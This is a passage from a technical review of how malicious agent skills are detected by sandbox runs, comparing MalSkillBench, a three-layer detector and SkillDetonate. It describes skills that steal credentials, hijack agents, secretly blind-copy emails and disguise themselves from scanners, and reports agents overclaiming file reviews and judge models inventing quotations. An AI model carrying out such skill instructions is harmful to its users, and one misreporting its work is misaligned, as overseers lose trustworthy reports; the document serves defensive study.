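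This test was almost certain to go well. The same people had used the same method to produce the malicious labels, so the test shows at most that the method reproduces its own verdicts. The harmless half was easy because it contained none of the password managers and security tools that the sandbox had flagged, and the test left out the 12 doubtful cases. The arithmetic is also wrong. The paper reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds, or three in all. With all 150 malicious skills caught, that gives a precision of 150 out of 153, or 98.0%.

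The even split also makes the result look better than it would in a real registry, where malicious skills are rare and far more harmless skills can trigger false alarms. The static detector described in *MalSkills* (2026) had 95% precision on an evenly split test set. On about 150,000 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them (65%).

Yang and colleagues supply a better test of the labels. They obtained the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues and classified them afresh:

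- 95 were malicious.
- 34 were benign.
- The other 28 were either "risky", meaning that they could do harm but had a legitimate aim, or "suspicious", meaning that their aim was unclear.

The second team confirmed 61% of the labels outright, or 78% if all 28 intermediate cases are counted as malicious. Both teams required intent to do harm, so a difference in definition explains little of the disagreement. A difference in evidence may explain more, because Liu and colleagues had recordings of each run, whereas Yang and colleagues appear to have worked from the files, which may no longer have shown what an outside server once delivered. Many of the skills are also hard to judge. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner based on a language model, three times on the same files, its verdict changed for 64% of the skills from this collection.

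The registries removed all 157 skills after being told of them, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. This is weak confirmation, since a registry loses little by removing a skill that researchers have reported with evidence. The removed skills also include the 34 that Yang and colleagues consider benign.

The released software did even worse when the *MalSkills* team re-ran it. They could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the software detected 6 of them. On another 200 skills, half of them malicious, it caught 9 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 10 of the 100 harmless ones. Some of the 57 repositories may have changed since the original study, and the software ran without the two reviewers. The *MalSkills* team was also promoting a rival detector, though they acknowledge that Liu and colleagues built theirs to survey the registries, not to serve as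 a finished detector. The software alone is no substitute for the review, and the best-supported part of the collection is the 95 skills that two teams have independently called malicious.

### How many attacks the runs missed

To estimate what they had missed, Liu and colleagues sampled 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and two researchers reviewed the sample. They attributed 93.2% of the non-confirmations (about 385 skills) to triggers that did not fire within the 60 seconds. Another 4.9% (about 20) were legitimate security tools. The remaining 1.9% (about 8) were attacks that the sandbox missed because they unfold over several sessions.

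Eight missed malicious skills in a sample of a tenth of the candidates suggest about 80 in all, though with so few cases the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 155. If the 157 confirmed labels are correct, the method's recall, the share of malicious skills it catches, was about two-thirds among the candidates, with a plausible range of 50% to 82%. This recall figure excludes any malicious skills among the 94,093 that the static scan had set aside.

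The estimate also leaves out the 93.2%, about 3,850 candidates, which the paper's appendix calls "dormant malware". If that is right, the sandbox caught about 4% of the malicious candidates.

That reading is hard to accept because it would mean that about 95% of the skills picked out by a simple pattern search were malicious, although the same paper warns that a match such as reading an environment variable may be ordinary configuration. It also conflicts with the account of the 605 skills that set off the sandbox but were not confirmed. If most of those were harmless tools, there were more than 300 of them, but the sample implies only about 200 legitimate tools among all 4,130 candidates. The three categories also leave no room for an ordinary skill that matched a pattern by accident. Many of the "dormant" skills probably contain code that runs only under certain conditions, as most programs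 do, and it is unknown how many would ever do harm.

### Why an uneventful run proves little

A run may execute only part of a program, depending on the input, the machine's files and settings, the date, the replies from other computers and whatever earlier runs left behind. A deployment script, for example, may stop at once if it finds no server settings. Hostile authors can use such conditions deliberately. Liu and colleagues found one skill that fetched a second program only on certain kinds of machine and at certain hours.

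Repeating the run helps only with behaviour that varies by chance. If a script misbehaves in one run out of ten, five runs will all look clean 59% of the time. Five clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only behaviour that would occur in more than about 45% of such runs. If the behaviour depends on a condition that the sandbox never meets, no number of identical runs will reveal it.

The evidence a clean result provides therefore depends on how many attacks the sandbox would have triggered, and the figures from Liu and colleagues show how much that evidence can vary. If the only missed attacks are the 80 or so estimated from the sample, about 5.5% of the candidates were malicious before the runs, compared with 1.9% of those left unconfirmed afterwards, a reduction of about two-thirds. If all the "dormant" skills are malicious too, the share falls only from 95.3% to 95.2%, and the runs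 provided almost no information about the skills they failed to confirm.

Longer runs would catch some delayed behaviour, but running 4,287 skills for one minute each already takes 71 hours of container time, and running each for a day would take almost 12 years. Running many containers at once would shorten the wait, but day-long runs would still miss a skill that activates on a date next year.

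A reviewer with a single skill has better options. The code often shows which conditions matter, so the reviewer can look for branches that the runs did not reach and set up the conditions to trigger them, such as a different date or machine name. For attacks that unfold over several sessions, the reviewer has to keep the container's files between sessions, because a fresh container lacks whatever the skill left for later. The record of the review should list anything that still has not run as untested.

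### Running the scripts alone or the whole skill

The confirmed skills contained 632 instances of malicious patterns, about four per skill. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and 8.5% in program files. The rest were in configuration files and elsewhere.

One publisher skews these figures. It made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each disguised as a connector to a different well-known brand, and those 85 account for 370 of the 632 instances. But even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, at least 62% of the remaining instances would be too.

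A reviewer who runs only the bundled scripts therefore tests the files that contain about one in twelve of the labelled problems. The share of malicious skills missed would be smaller than this suggests, because one skill can have problems both in its scripts and elsewhere. Still, the method can fail on skills like the template ones, which contained assurances that users' credentials were never transmitted and instructions to install a program from an outside server. When such a command is in the instructions, the bundled scripts can run without it. Similarly, according to *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub included a request for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

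The reviewer can catch much of this without an agent by copying each command from SKILL.md into the sandbox and running it. Other instructions involve no program. One skill in the study told the agent to blind-copy an outside address on certain emails and not to tell the user. The harm occurs only when an agent obeys, using an email tool the user has already approved.

The study's containers seem poorly suited to such cases. Liu and colleagues list Python and Node.js among the containers' contents but no agent, and none of their four grounds for manual review covers an agent turned against its user. They still class 16 of the 157 skills as "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions without running remote programs. They call all 157 behaviourally confirmed, but the reviewers presumably recognised many of the hijackers by reading the skills.

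To run the whole skill, a reviewer gives an agent the skill and a realistic task, then records everything the agent does. Agents also delete files and contact hosts on their own initiative, so the reviewer must work out which actions the skill caused, a problem that doesn't arise when running a script alone. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a test in which an agent does the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without it. The test then compares the two traces. The run without the skill is a baseline, like the empty Python script in the review of `csv-summary`. The test also repeats the task in a second environment, which contains a decoy that the task does not require. In one case, the agent deleted a folder and its contents without asking the user, but only when it had the skill. A scanner that read the files had passed the same skill because the skill's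 documentation promised a safeguard.

Running a skill through an agent can also miss harmful behaviour because the agent may not carry out the harmful instruction, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The trace is then clean, but a different model, or the same model on another task, might follow the instruction. It makes sense to run each script directly first, with varied inputs, and then run the whole skill several times with the model that will use it.

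## From a recorded run to a verdict: MalSkillBench and a three-layer detector

In the study of 4,287 suspicious skills, two researchers made the final decisions by hand. Registries could hardly do the same, because daily submissions on major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks, according to *MalSkillBench*. Two systems from 2026 automate much of the judging.

MalSkillBench is a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, and its team used recorded runs to confirm the attacks in the skills they generated. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines static findings, a recorded run and a language model's reasoning. The MalSkillBench team knew what each generated skill was supposed to do and only had to check whether it happened, whereas a detector also has to decide whether unfamiliar behaviour is malicious.

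### How MalSkillBench confirms an attack

The collection contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 3,214 are artificial. Each artificial skill comes with a list of indicators that should appear in the trace if the attack works, such as host names, file paths and commands. These indicators describe the harm, unlike the expected-behaviour list for `csv-summary`, which describes the skill's legitimate needs.

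The test container holds Python, strace, the file monitor inotifywait, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The verification program puts the skill where OpenCode looks for skills, then sends the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. Strace follows the agent and every process it starts. The run lasts at most 360 seconds and produces two outputs to judge: a trace of network, file and process events, and the text the agent wrote.

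For skills with harmful code, the program first applies fixed rules. If the indicators include a host, it searches the trace for attempts to look up or contact that host. It compares declared paths with the file events, and declared commands with the processes that started. It ignores traffic to the agent's own model provider because this is normal during operation.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then receives a summary of the trace and the list of expected behaviours. It labels each behaviour "observed", "not observed" or "ambiguous", cites the events it relied on, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. This step is meant to catch attacks that differ slightly from those the indicators describe, such as a script that steals the expected file with a command that is not on the list.

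A skill passes if at least one expected behaviour *e* meets this condition:

> a rule matches *e*, or the model's confidence in *e* is at least 0.7

The "or" makes the test lenient. The model can catch an attack that the rules missed, but a skill can also pass on the model's mistaken judgement alone. The test also requires only one behaviour, so a skill designed to read a key and send it to an outside host could pass with a trace that shows only the reading.

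Few of the code attacks were confirmed on so little evidence. Confirmed skills with harmful code matched a median of seven indicators, and skills that combined harmful code with harmful instructions matched a median of six. Seven matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, though a single match might be, for example if the agent opened a listed file for an unrelated reason.

### Why harmful instructions are harder to confirm

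| Where the harm lies | Skills tested | Confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Code and instructions together | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Instructions alone | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |

The team could revise and rerun a rejected skill up to three times, so these appear to be final rates, not first-attempt rates.

Harmful code has to make system calls to cause harm, but a harmful instruction may change only what the agent writes. It might make the agent slant its advice, drop a safety rule or reveal its confidential instructions. The language model behind an agent usually runs on a provider's servers, and honest and manipulated answers arrive over the same encrypted connection, so their system-call traces can be identical.

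For these skills, the program therefore examines the agent's text. Rules search it for telltale phrases, including standard refusal wordings, and the language model labels the attack "triggered" if the agent's behaviour changed as intended, "detected" if the agent noticed the attack and refused, or "ineffective" if the agent behaved normally. Both "triggered" and "detected" count as confirmation.

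Counting refusals makes sense for a collection of malicious skills, since a skill contains an attack whether or not a particular agent carries it out. But it means the attacks may have succeeded in fewer than 75.8% of cases.

*MalSkillBench* also states that instruction attacks leave no system-call trace, which is too broad. Of the 1,714 instruction-attack skills, 408 told the agent to act outside the conversation, for example by stealing credentials or installing a program. An agent that obeys makes the same kinds of system calls as a script would, and strace records them, but the published procedure judges instruction attacks by the agent's text alone. It confirmed 88.2% of the 408 skills and 72.0% of the other 1,306, which targeted the agent's reasoning or answers. The text is the behaviour in question for those 1,306, but for the 408 it may be only the agent's claim to have done something.

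Two researchers later examined 300 confirmed skills, 100 of each type, together with their raw traces. They judged all 300 to be malicious and correctly labelled. Because they found no errors in the 100 skills of each type, the error rate for each type is probably below 3%. The check did not cover the 543 skills that failed verification.

### A collection that favours sandboxes

Some of those 543 skills were presumably broken, and the collection is better without them because a script that stops at a syntax error harms nobody. Others may have contained working attacks that the agent happened to ignore, or that needed conditions the container did not provide. The admission test removed any such attacks, which are the ones a sandbox-based detector would find hardest to catch.

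The artificial part of MalSkillBench may therefore overstate how well detectors that run skills perform. Suppose such a detector catches 90% of the confirmed instruction attacks and none of the rejected ones. Its true recall would be 68% if every rejected skill could do harm somewhere else, and 90% if all of them were broken. For harmful code, the range would be 85% to 90%, because verification rejected few skills.

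The 703 skills that the team collected from real registries did not have to pass the sandbox test, so they lack this particular bias.

### Fixed rules and language models as judges

MalSkillBench could use exact rules because the destination of each attack's data was known in advance. A reviewer checking an unknown skill has no list of indicators, so they need rules that apply to any skill.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, tried this with four classes of rules. Their system raises an alert when a process:

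- reads credentials or other secrets
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's working folder
- runs a program from an untrusted location or gains extra privileges
- contacts a host that is not on the allowlist for the task

Each rule examines a single system call, and no language model takes part in the verdict. The researchers gave an agent five tasks with malicious skills and ran each task five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of these. They raised no alert in the other seven runs or in 25 control runs without the malicious instruction. (Even so, 32 quiet runs on five tasks can't rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent.)

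All four misses involved the same attack, in which a script changed a code repository's settings so that a later command could send the code to a hostile server. The change was inside the working folder, where the agent was allowed to write, and nothing contacted the server during the run. A rule against such changes would catch the attack, but it would also flag every skill whose job is to configure repositories, so the verdict depends on what the skill is for, as it does with file deletion.

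A language model can take a skill's declared purpose into account, but its accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it receives. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, tested several methods on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. A scanner that used a model to judge the skills' files caught 49 malicious skills but flagged 45 harmless ones. Their own system, which runs each skill on tasks chosen to exercise its riskiest functions and judges the resulting trace, caught 44 and wrongly flagged 4.

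A scanner's detection rate also depends on the model behind it. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner AI-Infra-Guard caught 94.0% of 117 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 61.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. An organisation that changes its scanner's model therefore can't assume the detection rate will stay the same.

Models can also produce false evidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, had three small models read transcripts of agents that had received malicious skills. Each model had to quote a line showing that the agent had run the harmful command or intended to. In early tests, one of the three produced a fake quotation in most of the cases it labelled as successful attacks. The researchers then added a program that discards a verdict of successful attack unless the quoted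 line, or at least six consecutive words of it, appears in the transcript. The program catches fake quotations but not real ones that the model misinterpreted. The three models' verdicts agreed moderately well for one of the two agents in the study, and no better than chance for the other.

Zhao and colleagues divide the work differently. After their static scanner has flagged a suspicious step in a skill, a language model may write the task that is meant to trigger it, and an agent carries out the task in a sandbox. Neither may decide the outcome. Fixed rules compare the recorded events with the scanner's prediction and give one of three results:

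- **Confirmed:** the run reached the suspicious step and the harm followed, for example when a decoy key appeared in outgoing traffic.
- **Refuted:** the run demonstrably reached the step under full monitoring, and the predicted harm did not follow.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, including a refusal by the agent, a time-out or a step that the run never reached.

The third result keeps an uneventful run from counting as a clean one.

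### A sandbox whose agent skips dangerous steps

Truong-Le and colleagues try to record an attack without letting it happen, whereas most of the sandboxes described so far let the attack run and record what it does. They run each skill once, for up to 300 seconds, in a Docker container with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They tell it to treat everything in the skill as untrusted and to do only safe local work, such as set-up checks, dry runs and examples with dummy files. It must skip any dangerous instruction, write down the command and the reason for skipping it, and carry on.

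Here the record includes the dangerous command and any harmless steps that came after it, whereas if the agent simply refused, the reviewer might learn only that it stopped.

However, no technical barrier blocks the dangerous command. The safeguard depends on the agent's judgement about what to skip. If the agent runs a bundled script without noticing a harmful line, that line will execute. The container then has to limit the damage, and the recorders will show what happened.

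The agent also decides which of the permitted steps to try, so another run might produce different evidence.

### What the agent did and what it says it did

The detector collects four kinds of evidence from each run:

- the agent's actions, both those it performed and those it reports having skipped
- system calls and processes, recorded by strace
- network traffic, recorded by tcpdump
- changes to files, found by comparing the home and temporary folders before and after the run

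The agent's own output is the main source for the first kind. Truong-Le and colleagues accept only system calls, network records and file changes as proof that an action took place, and do not count the agent's statements about its actions as evidence.

An agent may write that it refused to send the user's credentials to a server even if the skill never asked for them, since the agent could be describing a general risk. The statement also does not show that any credentials left the container. The detector therefore checks where the idea came from. It counts an instruction in SKILL.md to send credentials as evidence of dangerous intent, but gives much less weight to an idea that appears only in the agent's output. Neither a warning about credential theft in a skill's documentation nor a failed installation counts as direct evidence of an attack.

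Agents misreport their work often enough to justify the rule. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, including a security audit. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. An agent that reports checking every file in a skill and finding no problems may therefore not have opened the file that contains one.

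Similar errors appear in ordinary programming work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

Even an agent's accurate account can leave out the harm, because the agent usually sees only a script's output. Bühler and colleagues illustrate this with a citation-checking skill whose script uploads the user's private login keys and then performs the requested check. The agent's log contains one successful command, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to an outside host.

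By the same standard, some of MalSkillBench's confirmations are weak. If an instruction told the agent to steal a file and the agent wrote that it had done so, the text alone would not prove the theft. The trace from the same run could show whether the agent took the file.

### From evidence to a score

The detector next groups related observations into patterns. For example, the pattern "download and execute" consists of a download, a change that makes the downloaded file executable, and the start of a new process. Each pattern has a base severity of 40, 70 or 100. The detector multiplies this by a factor that depends on the quality of the evidence, then applies a limit if there is one.

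| Evidence for the pattern | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of a security risk with no source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| Weak supporting sign that the run did not show | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| Intention without a clear enough source | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Intention traced to a specific command, path or piece of code | 0.70 | None |
| Dangerous command found in the skill and skipped by the agent | 0.85 | At least 85 |
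| Behaviour observed in the run | 1.00 | None |
| Observed behaviour that several independent records support | 1.15 | None |

The threshold for calling a skill malicious is 35. The limits in the first three rows are all below that, so no single weak sign can reach it. A dangerous command that the agent skipped scores at least 85, which is enough by itself. Directly observed high-risk malicious behaviour scores 100.

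The detector then combines the adjusted pattern scores:

> score = min(100, strongest + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence point to the skill. It no longer applies once the run has shown malicious behaviour directly.

Take a skill with three patterns. The first has a base severity of 100, but its evidence is an intention traced to a command in SKILL.md, so it scores 100 × 0.70 = 70. The other two score 40 each after adjustment. With a bonus of 5, the total is 70 + 0.1 × (40 + 40) + 5 = 83.

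The formula counts the strongest pattern in full and the others at a tenth, which avoids the problems of a simple average or sum. Averaging the three patterns would give 50, so the two minor findings would make the serious one look less serious. Adding them would give 150, and four or five trivial findings could push a harmless skill to the maximum.

There is less evidence for the specific numbers. Truong-Le and colleagues developed the patterns on a separate set of skills, but did not test how the results would change with different multipliers, limits or bonuses. They also warn that the score is not a probability, so a score of 83 does not mean that a skill is 83% likely to be malicious.

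### Results on 140 skills

The third layer of the detector is a group of language models that receives the score, the runtime evidence, the static findings and the skill itself. The static findings come from 58,674 rules for recognising suspicious files. One model plans the investigation, smaller models carry out the tasks it sets, and another weighs their findings against the skill's stated purpose and gives the final verdict with citations. The models can also consult stored reports on known attacks.

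Truong-Le and colleagues tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had set aside during development. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.35 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but an F1 of 0.50.

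| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence brought the largest improvement. It helped the models catch nine more malicious skills and removed 16 of the 21 false alarms.

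Static findings without runtime evidence made the models much too reluctant to flag skills, and they missed 26 more malicious skills than they had when judging from the content alone. Most of the static rules were not written for skills, so their alerts are a poor sign of malice. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran the scanner YARA separately, it produced an average of 106 alerts for each harmless skill and 60 for each malicious one. Such noise may have led the models to dismiss most alerts.

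With both static and runtime evidence, the models caught every malicious skill they had caught with runtime evidence alone, plus five more. This is only weak evidence that static findings help. If they made no difference, five changes would still all go in the same direction about one time in 16.

### Where the improvement came from

The researchers ran Cisco Skill Scanner with its optional language model on the same 140 skills. It also caught 68 of the 80 malicious ones, but it flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones, while the full system flagged 5.

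Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems did not use equally capable models. Cisco's scanner ran with Qwen3:8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The full system used the same model for routine tasks but a model with 122 billion parameters for planning and the final verdict. It also had the runtime evidence and the stored reports. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the sandbox.

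The comparison in the table is fairer because the same models do the reasoning in all four rows, but it doesn't isolate the effect of running the skills. Part of the runtime evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.8, which reads each skill and lists the commands it considers too dangerous to run. The final model therefore receives another language model's opinion along with the system calls. Some of the rise in F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 may be due to that opinion, which Opus could have given without running anything. A test in which Opus only read the skills would separate the two effects.

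The choice of skills probably helped as well. The researchers drew the test set from a collection in which half of the malicious skills came from MalSkillBench. If they took these at random, about four in five are artificial skills that had already passed one sandbox test. Some of the instruction attacks had passed because an agent noticed and refused them, and the new detector rewards the same reaction.

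Two-thirds of the harmless skills in the whole collection came from a public list, and nobody checked them independently, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct. The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. If one skill in a hundred in a marketplace were malicious, the measured rate of 8% would mean nearly ten false alarms for every malicious skill caught.

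### A verdict that overruled the evidence

One of the five false alarms shows how the layers can conflict. The skill, `research-lookup`, searches for information through an online service. Its documentation contains an installation command that downloads and immediately runs a vendor's script, and its code sends an API key to that service. Malicious skills do both of these things, but so do many ordinary ones.

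The runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. (Two weak patterns at the limit of 25 would give exactly this figure.) The system's report states that the run produced no evidence of malware and that the installation command was a harmless set-up step, both with a confidence of 100. The same report also lists the command as remote code execution (confidence 92) and the use of the key as data theft (confidence 90). The final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92.

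The fixed formula had weighted the evidence about right, but a language model then overrode it. The model must be able to do this in other cases, because a sandbox run may not trigger an attack that is plain from the files. But a verdict that contradicts the system's own findings should go to a human reviewer. The system can refer a skill to one if three rounds of investigation leave the case unresolved, but it referred none of the 140 test skills.

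## Following secrets through a run: SkillDetonate

The question in the `research-lookup` false alarm was whether the skill was stealing an API key or using it to log in to a service. An ordinary trace often doesn't show which, because it doesn't connect the key a program reads with the data it later sends. SkillDetonate, a research system published in July 2026, makes that connection by running a skill in a sandbox, labelling each secret the skill reads, and tracking the label through files, programs and the agent's own text. Fixed rules then decide whether the skill is "malicious" or "safe".

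Malware researchers have long used taint tracking to follow secrets through ordinary programs. In a skill, a secret may also pass through a language model, where a monitor that records only system calls can't follow it.

The SkillDetonate team also found that disguising a skill without changing its harmful behaviour defeats most static scanners. Even a well-disguised skill must read a secret and send it somewhere to steal it, and SkillDetonate watches for those two events.

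### Markers in place of secrets

SkillDetonate gives the skill to an unmodified agent in a Docker container. The published tests used OpenCode as the agent, with a DeepSeek model. A file layer built with FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), a Linux feature, sits between the container's programs and the disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* page defines such a filesystem as one where an ordinary process supplies the data and other programs read it through the kernel as usual. A script opens a file with a normal system call, but SkillDetonate chooses what the script receives.

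The response depends on the file:

- If the file belongs to the skill, the script gets the real contents.
- If the file is on the operator's list of sensitive files, such as anything in `~/.ssh`, the script gets a new marker, for example `#data1`. SkillDetonate notes which file the marker stands for.
- If the file is anything else, the script gets an error saying that it does not exist. (Python's own libraries must be exempt, or no Python script could start.)

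The markers work like decoy credentials, but nobody has to place them in advance because the file layer creates one for any path that matches the list. A marker is less convincing than a good decoy, though, since `#data1` doesn't look like a cloud key.

The container connects directly to the internet. A successful theft delivers only a marker, but a malicious skill can still download and run a real program, so the host needs the same protection as in any other detonation.

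### From one program to the next

SkillDetonate records system calls with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Because the recorder is in the kernel, a script can't reach it without escaping from the container, whereas the script in the `csv-summary` review could reach strace.

From the recorded calls, SkillDetonate builds a graph of processes and files. It identifies each file by its inode, the kernel's own record of the file, which stays the same if a program renames the file. Labels spread through the graph by a simple rule:

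> if a process reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label

The rule doesn't depend on what the files contain, so the label survives if the script compresses, encodes or encrypts the key. Encrypted connections are also less of an obstacle, because SkillDetonate can check whether the data carry a label and where they are going without reading the message.

The rule is imprecise, however. A label on a file means that the process had read a secret before writing the file, but the file may not contain the secret. If a script reads a login key to download a repository and then writes a summary of the code, the summary gets a label too.

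A script may also read, encode and send a key within one process, without writing a file in between. To track the key in this case, SkillDetonate uses special text and byte values that keep their label when the script encodes them.

### Through the agent's own text

Sometimes the agent reads the secret itself, for example when it follows an instruction in a malicious SKILL.md to attach the user's configuration file to a support request. The agent then sends the file's contents to its language model, usually on a provider's servers, and the model returns a command to run. A system-call trace shows encrypted traffic in both directions and then a new command, but nothing that connects the command to the file.

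The agent never received the key, only the marker `#data1`, which SkillDetonate created for one particular file. If `#data1` appears in a later command, it must have come from that file, so SkillDetonate treats the command as carrying the secret. This works as long as the marker is still recognisable in what the agent writes.

### Instructions that appear during the run

A skill can also write new instructions while it runs. Someone who read the folder beforehand would not have seen them, and the agent might never open them during a short test.

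SkillDetonate therefore counts every file that appears in the skill's folder during the run as part of the skill. If a file's extension suggests written instructions, as `.md` does, SkillDetonate passes its text to the agent in the same session. The agent carries out the new instructions as if they had been in the skill from the start, and the recorder captures the results.

### The two rules

SkillDetonate has a confidentiality rule and an integrity rule, and the operator can adjust both. Under the confidentiality rule, labelled data may reach an outside host only if the host is on an allowlist. Under the integrity rule, the skill may cause files to be written only in permitted folders, such as its own, and must not install, download or run programs from untrusted sources.

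The integrity rule could catch destructive skills like those that Chen and colleagues' static scanner missed, because a command that deletes a user's projects changes a folder the skill has no permission to modify. SkillDetonate might still miss them, because the file layer reports most of the user's files as missing, so the script may find nothing to delete.

Neither rule depends on the skill's declared purpose. An author therefore can't excuse a theft by mentioning it in the description, but the operator's lists must allow everything honest skills need. For example, `research-lookup` sends an API key to the service it searches. Unless the operator has listed that service's host, SkillDetonate may classify the skill as malicious for breaking the confidentiality rule. The skill's installation command, which downloads and runs a vendor's script, could similarly break the integrity rule.

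For a single skill, the reviewer can take the permitted hosts from the expected-behaviour list. A marketplace would need one long list for all its skills, and any host on it could receive stolen data without triggering an alert.

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) gives an example of this weakness. A skill writes a report and emails it to the recipient named in the task. A malicious copy also emails the user's credentials file to the same address, which an allowlist has to permit. In the paper's tests, 75.0% of the attempted attacks got past a fixed allowlist. Some of those attacks were designed to reuse the task's recipient, so the figure doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed this way.

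Gao and colleagues did not test SkillDetonate, which they class as a pre-installation check. Their own system runs while the skill is in use and compares the recipient, content and amount of each outgoing message with what the current task requires. A pre-installation check can't make that comparison because nobody has set the task yet. In the tests, their system stopped every attempted attack without blocking any harmless runs.

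### One key from read to send

Suppose a new version of `csv-summary` hides its theft better. The operator has listed `~/.aws/credentials` as sensitive and has not put `csv-stats.example` on the allowlist.

| What happens | What SkillDetonate does |
|---|---|
| The summary script, process 21, opens `~/.aws/credentials` | Returns `#data1` and labels process 21 |
| Process 21 compresses the text and saves it as `cache/stats.gz` in the skill's folder | Labels the new file |
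| Process 21 starts a second program, process 22, which opens `cache/stats.gz` | Labels process 22 |
| Process 22 sends the file to `csv-stats.example` over an encrypted connection | Reports a breach of the confidentiality rule |

Strace would have recorded all four events, but a search for the decoy key's value would have found nothing after the first event, because compression had changed the value. The reviewer would have had to link the events using file names and process numbers, which is easy in a short trace but hard in one with ten thousand lines.

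The two methods differ more on a skill that reads the key and does nothing else with it. The reviewer of `csv-summary` would reject the skill, but SkillDetonate would pass it because reading a secret breaks neither rule. SkillDetonate therefore avoids rejecting legitimate tools that use keys, but it would also pass a skill that reads a key during the test and sends it only under other conditions.

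### Results on artificial skills

The team first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a set of artificial skills, leaving out attacks that rely on social engineering. They used 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and in two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious skills across the three forms and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. A fourth form, made with a disguise from a separate project, lowered the detection rate to 94.8%.

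For comparison, the team ran Cisco's static scanner on the same skills. They also gave each skill to the agent and model that SkillDetonate uses and asked whether the skill was malicious. The table includes results on real malicious skills, also in three forms.

| Method | Artificial attacks caught, four forms | Harmless skills flagged | Real attacks caught, original form | Real attacks caught, three forms | Seconds per skill |
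|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's static scanner | 44.5% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 39.4% | 21 |
| Agent asked for its opinion | 56.0% | 14.0% | 84.1% | 73.4% | 38 |
| SkillDetonate | 94.8% | 2.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 153 |

SkillDetonate's advantage is that its results changed little when skills were disguised. On real, undisguised skills, the static scanner caught more and took a seventh of the time. The SkillDetonate paper recommends keeping static scanners as a quick first filter, but not relying on them to decide whether to trust a skill.

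The 2.0% false-positive rate is based on much less evidence than the detection rates. There were 3 false alarms in 150 tests, which covered only 50 skills in three forms each. Even if all 150 tests were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%. The team reports no false-positive rate for harmless skills from a real marketplace.

### What data tracking adds

The team switched off data tracking in one test and the handling of new instructions in another to find out what each part contributes to the system.

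| Version | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without data tracking | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without following new instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Without data tracking, SkillDetonate caught almost as many malicious skills but flagged 24 of the 150 harmless samples instead of 3. It could still detect that a skill had opened a sensitive file or contacted a host, but not whether the file's contents had gone to that host. Harmless skills routinely do both. For example, a deployment tool might read a login key and then download a public package from an unrelated host.

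Following new instructions matters for detection. Almost the entire drop to 74.7% came from one disguised form, in which the harmful instructions became readable text only once the skill was running. The detection rate for that form fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

### Results on real skills

The real malicious skills came from MalSkillBench, which collected 703 from registries. The SkillDetonate team kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate caught an average of 87.3% of these across the three forms, or about 543.

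The team excluded 81 skills for what they call engineering reasons, but somebody checking new skills can't leave out the ones that are hard to test. The detection rate across all 703 skills would be 77% (543 skills) if SkillDetonate missed all 81, and 89% if it caught them all. The team describes 87.3% as a lower bound, but that would be true only if SkillDetonate did at least as well on the excluded skills. Some of those need another operating system or have effects that system calls don't show, so the rate across all 703 is probably nearer 77%.

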